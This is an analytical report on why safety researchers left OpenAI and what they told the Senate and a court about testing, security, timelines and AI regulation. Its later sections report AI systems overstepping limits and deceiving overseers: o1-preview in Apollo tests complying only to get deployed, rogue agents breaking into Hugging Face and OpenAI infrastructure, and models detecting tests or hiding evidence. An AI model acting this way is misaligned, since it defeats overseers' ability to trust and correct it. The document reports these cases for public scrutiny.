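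Testing real models lets researchers see what goes wrong instead of guessing. But the Superalignment team was preparing for systems whose answers people cannot reliably judge, and tests that depend on human judgement could miss their most serious faults. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog asked Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, whether safety would always lag behind capability if AI research remained purely empirical. "Well yes, that's the fear!" Aaronson replied in *Openness on OpenAI*, adding that this was why the field urgently wanted better theory.

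Altman was blunter in 2026, when he told *The New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. A company representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

### Limits on publishing and the wish for independence

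Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage both found it hard to publish at OpenAI, but they gave different reasons. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish.

Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on every topic important to him. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He had no evident wish to embarrass OpenAI, so his account is good evidence that its limits were tight. It is weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's claim about who was behind them. Fortune (2024) compared Brundage's difficulty with an earlier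 dispute, in which Altman berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He doubted that anyone can be fully impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and he thought the public was right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He thought the remaining work, on how governments and society should prepare, would be easier to do outside the company.

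Brundage's best-known line is "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he added that the world was not ready either. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready in 2024 was different from being off track to be ready in time, so the line was not an accusation against his employer. He did not rank OpenAI below its competitors. He called recent additions to its board "steps in the right direction" and encouraged many people to work there.

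Brundage was more worried about competition across the industry. Companies expect their rivals to cut corners and have no reliable way to check, so each has a reason to do the same. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation when he announced his exit in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and thought that even if a company was determined to be careful, others could catch up by taking risks. If Brundage and Adler are right, better leaders at OpenAI would not be enough, because they would face the same pressure. Kokotajlo also thought incentives distorted the companies' judgement, but he put more weight on the conduct of the people in charge.

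### Sutskever and Schulman

When he resigned, Sutskever wrote on X that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him, and he soon founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

Sutskever's private writing was much harsher than his farewell. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that *The New Yorker* obtained memos compiled by Sutskever and others, which its reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". One of Sutskever's memos listed patterns in Altman's behaviour, starting with "Lying". Sutskever may have changed his mind, since he publicly regretted his part in firing Altman. He may also have wanted to leave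 politely. Either way, his farewell is weak evidence that he had no concerns about safety.

Schulman went further than Sutskever and denied the most obvious explanation for his exit, writing in August 2024, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" and that he wanted to return to hands-on technical work alongside people at Anthropic. He was also confident that OpenAI would "continue to thrive without me", as quoted in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He left Anthropic about five months later to join Murati's new company, but Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, could not establish why.

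Schulman's statement contradicts the impression Leike's gave, though both men could be honest. Leike described the months before May, when his team could not get enough compute. Schulman wrote three months later, after taking over work on the risks of stronger models, and the two may have counted different kinds of research as alignment. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms by then, so fear of breaching a contract does not easily explain Schulman's praise. His case is also evidence against Kokotajlo's suspicion that others who left broadly agreed with him about OpenAI, though Kokotajlo admitted he was guessing and could not vouch for every case.

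### Who spoke and who stayed quiet

These explanations come from people who chose to speak, most of them when they left or afterwards. People who have just given up a good job have reason to emphasize its problems, and those who hope to work with former colleagues again have reason to be kind. Until late May 2024, the exit contracts also discouraged criticism, so praise or silence from that spring is less informative than praise or silence from later in the year. The contracts affected Kokotajlo's account least because he refused to sign.

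Employees who stayed had fewer reasons to explain themselves in public, but Aaronson did. He was still on leave from his university to work at OpenAI when Leike resigned. He held no equity and, as far as he knew, was under no non-disparagement agreement. He wrote that in two years there he had "never once found a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and that the people he met were "dead serious" about getting AI right. He admitted that he had mostly met colleagues who cared about safety.

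Aaronson also knew most of the people who had left and had spoken to many of them afterwards. He thought their view of the leaders' motives was probably closer to his own than to that of a blog reader who thought Altman insincere. If he was right, many of those who left doubted the company's judgement and incentives more than its sincerity. Aaronson thought it fair to ask "whether even good intentions can survive bad incentives".

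He suggested that people who take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously can reasonably demand far more of OpenAI than of an ordinary company. He thought OpenAI did well by ordinary standards.

### The objection that AGI was decades away

Many prominent researchers did not take that possibility seriously in 2024. Andrew Ng, who cofounded the AI research group Google Brain, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said publicly that AGI was still decades off, Goldman reported in August. They thought AI could help with what they saw as the real threats to humanity, such as climate change and pandemics, and that fear of AGI would lead to laws that punished developers and held back innovation. Some sceptics doubted that larger generative models would ever lead to AGI, according to Axios. Others thought talk of doom flattered AI researchers and distracted from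 discrimination, scams and lost jobs.

OpenAI could reasonably have put current products first in 2024 and left much of the Superalignment team's work for later if AGI was decades away, but that estimate now looks much too long. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, gave a better-than-even chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo now runs, concluded in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel that November, even Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

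These forecasts concern different milestones, and any of them could be wrong. They weaken the argument that OpenAI had plenty of time, but they do not settle whether AGI would be hard to control or whether strict laws would do more harm than good. They also do not affect Krueger's complaints about accountability and present-day harm, some of which the sceptics shared.

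## Testimony to the Senate and in court

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders gave opinions about OpenAI's character and likely conduct, as its former staff had mostly done until then, but he also made factual claims that can be checked against the company's own publications and later events.

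### AGI in as little as three years

William Saunders called it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, which would mean September 2027 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). When Senator Richard Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders gave "at least a 10% chance" of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). He thought it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years, but argued that even a one-in-ten chance justified far more preparation than he had seen at OpenAI.

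Toner told the senators that many people inside the leading companies expected AGI in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. Mitchell did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine and preferred to judge systems on specific tasks. Harris thought the date mattered little for lawmakers, because rules on liability, licensing and labelling would help with both present and future harms.

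As of early December 2026, nine months of Saunders's three years remain. AGI as OpenAI defines it has not arrived, but the company's critics are no longer the only people who think it might by September 2027. Legg and the AI Futures Project both forecast 2027 as a serious possibility. If AGI has not arrived by that September, Saunders will not have been proved wrong, because he thought a longer wait was more likely.

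### The gold medal

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious computing contest to winning a gold medal. He had trained for the contest for years in high school, and the model did better than he had. He did not name the contest, but OpenAI had published results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics five days earlier.

Contestants at the Olympiad have ten hours to solve six programming problems and may submit up to 50 answers to each. They keep their best result on every part of a problem, so extra submissions can't lower their score. OpenAI entered a version of o1 that it had trained further on programming. The system wrote thousands of candidate programs, and a selection procedure designed by OpenAI's staff chose 50 to submit. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the system scored 213 points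 and came in the 49th percentile.

The gold medal came from a separate run in which OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the limit for human contestants. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts the gold threshold at about 360 points out of 600.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specially trained o1, submissions picked at random | 50 | 156 (average) |
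| Specially trained o1, in the contest | 50 | 213 |
| Specially trained o1, relaxed limit | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, tested later on the same problems | 50 | 395.64 |

The gap between 213 and 362 suggests that the system could often write a winning program but could not reliably pick it out of thousands. Saunders left out the relaxed limit, and without it his claim is wrong. OpenAI did not publish an Olympiad score for its earlier model, GPT-4o, so "failing to qualify" is hard to check. The improvement was still large. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors, and the specially trained o1 did better than 93% of them.

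His claim came true within a year. OpenAI's next model, o3, passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions, though only in a test after the event. At the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI's general-purpose models reached a gold-level score under the same time and submission limits as human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

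### Biological weapons

Saunders described o1 as the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. His description closely follows OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, which rated the risk "medium" for o1-preview, the version released that month. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "low", as noted in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post on the company's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. So o1 was the first OpenAI model to reach "medium", though the company's ratings do not show whether a competitor's model had reached that level earlier.

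OpenAI based the rating on several tests. In one, biologists compared the models' answers with answers written by human experts. They judged a version of o1-preview without its final safety training more accurate than the experts 72% of the time, compared with 51.5% for GPT-4o. In another, six biologists used o1-preview for a week, and all found that it helped them beyond what they could get from the internet. But it did no better than GPT-4o on problems about cloning genes, and OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet automate laboratory tasks.

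Saunders was careful to say "experts". He did not mention OpenAI's view that the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal, or its conclusion that the models did not enable non-experts to create a threat. OpenAI argued that a novice would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. The LessWrong post disputes how much the tests showed about novices, because finding that a model helps experts does not settle whether it also helps novices.

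### Speed and rigour in testing

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Under questioning, he explained that the company would promise customers a release date and only then work out how much safety testing it could do in the time left.

Toner gave the example of Microsoft releasing GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the joint deployment safety board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review products that used OpenAI's models. Microsoft first denied to *The New York Times* that its tests in India had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had used an early version. The episode is good evidence that the review process was weak, but less direct evidence that OpenAI itself was hasty, because on Toner's account Microsoft released the model.

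The o1 system card also offers some support for Saunders. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and tested it until 9 September, three days before the release, but could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. OpenAI also ran many of its tests on a near-final version, which solved 26.7% of a set of high-school hacking challenges, while the final model solved 43%. The difference did not change OpenAI's "low" rating for cybersecurity because the final model still did poorly on harder challenges. A similar difference in a more capable model could matter a great deal.

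Senator Josh Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's Senate testimony, in which he said that OpenAI tested extensively and brought in outside experts before each release. She replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but she questioned how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. She said she had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions of progress were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong.

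### Whether staff could have stolen GPT-4

Saunders said that for long periods, vulnerabilities at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Saunders blamed the company's goal of "maintaining research velocity", which made OpenAI reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers down.

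Other evidence supports the general complaint about OpenAI's security more than the specific one. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Aschenbrenner had also criticised OpenAI's security in his memo. The company told the *Times* that it disagreed with his account and had dealt with the 2023 incident before he joined.

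The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced plans to divide access to internal information more strictly and to hire more security staff. This fits Saunders's account, though a growing company might do the same without having had such serious gaps. The claim that hundreds of people could have taken GPT-4 depends mainly on his word. It is credible because he was speaking under oath about systems he had used himself, but he did not describe the vulnerabilities or say when OpenAI fixed them.

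### Superalignment and the problem it left unsolved

Saunders said the Superalignment team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Leike's posts and Kahn's sources support his account of a struggle for computing power, the best corroborated of his claims about the company. This does not show that the shortage drove each of them out, and Sutskever, one of the two leaders, gave a different reason for leaving.

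The team's task had been to control systems that could manipulate their supervisors or hide bad behaviour until after release. Saunders said nobody knew how to do this. OpenAI had just published an early example of the problem. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave o1-preview a goal that conflicted with its developers' goals, then varied whether the model had evidence that it was already in use. The model sometimes followed the developers' goals during testing. Its stated reason was that this would get it deployed and let it pursue its own goal afterwards.

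These were artificial settings in which Apollo had strongly pushed the model towards its goal. Apollo did not think o1-preview could cause a catastrophe this way, though its tests could not rule that out. Still, the result shows that researchers could already produce in a laboratory what Saunders described.

### What Saunders asked Congress to do

Saunders wanted the government to have a clear point of contact for people with concerns about AI companies, with staff who understood the subject and could act. He also wanted legal protection for employees who report a suspected risk to society, even if no law has been broken. To explain why, he described OpenAI's exit agreement but didn't mention that the company had dropped its terms in May. He appended the Right to Warn letter to his written testimony.

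Saunders asked for mandatory testing by third parties before and after release, with the results shared, and supported a proposal by Blumenthal and Hawley for an independent oversight body and transparency rules. Blumenthal asked whether such regulation would hold back innovation or help China. Saunders answered that a large AI disaster would do more damage to the industry, as Chernobyl had to nuclear power, and that a lead over China was worth little if China could steal the models. He favoured rules that apply only once tests show that a system has reached a dangerous level of ability. Companies would know the requirements in advance, instead of arguing about them after they had spent billions of dollars and had a product ready to ship.

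### The letter on SB 1047

Saunders had already backed a bill with some of these features. On 22 August 2024, he and Kokotajlo wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of the state legislature in support of SB 1047. They wrote that the bill would make developers of the most powerful models publish a safety and security protocol (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*). It would also protect employees who warned the state attorney general of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allow penalties for companies that misled the public if this led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

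They cited the release in India, the 2023 security breach and threats made to users by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology. They accepted that none of these incidents had been catastrophic, but argued that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that Congress was unlikely to act in time and could override a California law later if it did. They answered the warning that developers would leave the state by saying that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. They also pointed out that OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to most of the requirements. That is a strong reply to the objection that the requirements were impractical, but a company can reasonably accept a practice and still object to being sued over how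 well it follows it.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, twelve days after Saunders testified. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it might give the public false confidence while smaller models proved just as dangerous. California revived the idea of published safety protocols and some of the whistleblower protection in SB 53 the following year.

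### The former employees' brief in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024. He accused the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Krueger, Ngo, Adler and Rosie Campbell, asked the court to consider a brief in the case. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that might have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The former employees argued that this control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to persuade people like them to join. They said removing it would therefore break a promise to staff as well as to the public.

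The brief was a legal argument from interested outsiders, and no lawyer cross-examined its signatories. But it is useful evidence of what OpenAI told its recruits, because twelve people from different teams gave a consistent account. In May 2025, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

### Campbell's testimony and the verdict

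The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. On 7 May, Musk's lawyers called Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after the board crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced. When her team closed, OpenAI let its members look for other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without that work.

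Campbell also told the jury that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board reviewed it. Toner had described the same episode to the Senate, so Campbell's testimony was a second account from inside OpenAI, but the incident was already public knowledge.

OpenAI dissolved both of its long-term safety teams in 2024, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October, although the newspaper's report implies that both closed at the end of the year.

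Cross-examining Campbell, OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the huge amounts of computing power that AI development needs, which the company obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products required it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI maintained that it could not pursue its mission without funding on that scale. Her answer is much easier to defend if the mission is mainly to make AGI safe than if OpenAI has to build AGI itself.

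Some of her evidence helped the defence more. She said xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She had also supported Altman's return in November 2023 because she thought OpenAI might otherwise fall apart and be absorbed by Microsoft. This is another reason not to read the staff letter from the board crisis as a vote of confidence in Altman's record on safety. Toner testified that the board had fired Altman mainly over his leadership and honesty, not because it thought ChatGPT was unsafe.

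The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the company never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to help xAI by damaging a competitor. The judge had warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict did not address whether OpenAI's models or its testing were safe, so neither outcome would have shown whether Campbell's account of the safety teams was accurate.

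### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony in 2026

Kokotajlo testified to a different Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, with Hawley in the chair. In the published version, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry. Both reasons match what he wrote in 2024.

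He said that AI systems now write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which are starting to train them to do the rest of the research. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. People would then resemble a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing. Six weeks later, his group moved its forecast to an earlier date.

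Kokotajlo feared that people would fail to notice if such systems were pursuing the wrong goals, for three reasons:

- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are becoming so good at hacking that they might be able to erase the evidence of what they have done.

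His main example was the group of about a thousand AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They knew the break-in was outside their assigned tasks, yet they had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests. The example supports his point about tests. It supports his fear that people would not notice less clearly, since OpenAI did discover the break-in, but he was worried about what more capable systems could hide in a year or two.

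Kokotajlo's first recommendation was much greater transparency. He said there had been several groups of rogue agents, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure, but that METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident and had six days on the company's premises. Saunders had asked for independent testing two years earlier. Kokotajlo complained that outsiders still saw only what the company chose to show them.

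Second, he recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest for safety research and to serve customers more cheaply.

A rule like this would need a workable line between safety research and other AI research, which may be hard to draw. For example, the automated alignment researcher that Superalignment had planned could probably also have helped build more powerful models. Kokotajlo proposed judging the policy by its results. If companies were really slowing down, he said, it would show in their progress towards automated research.
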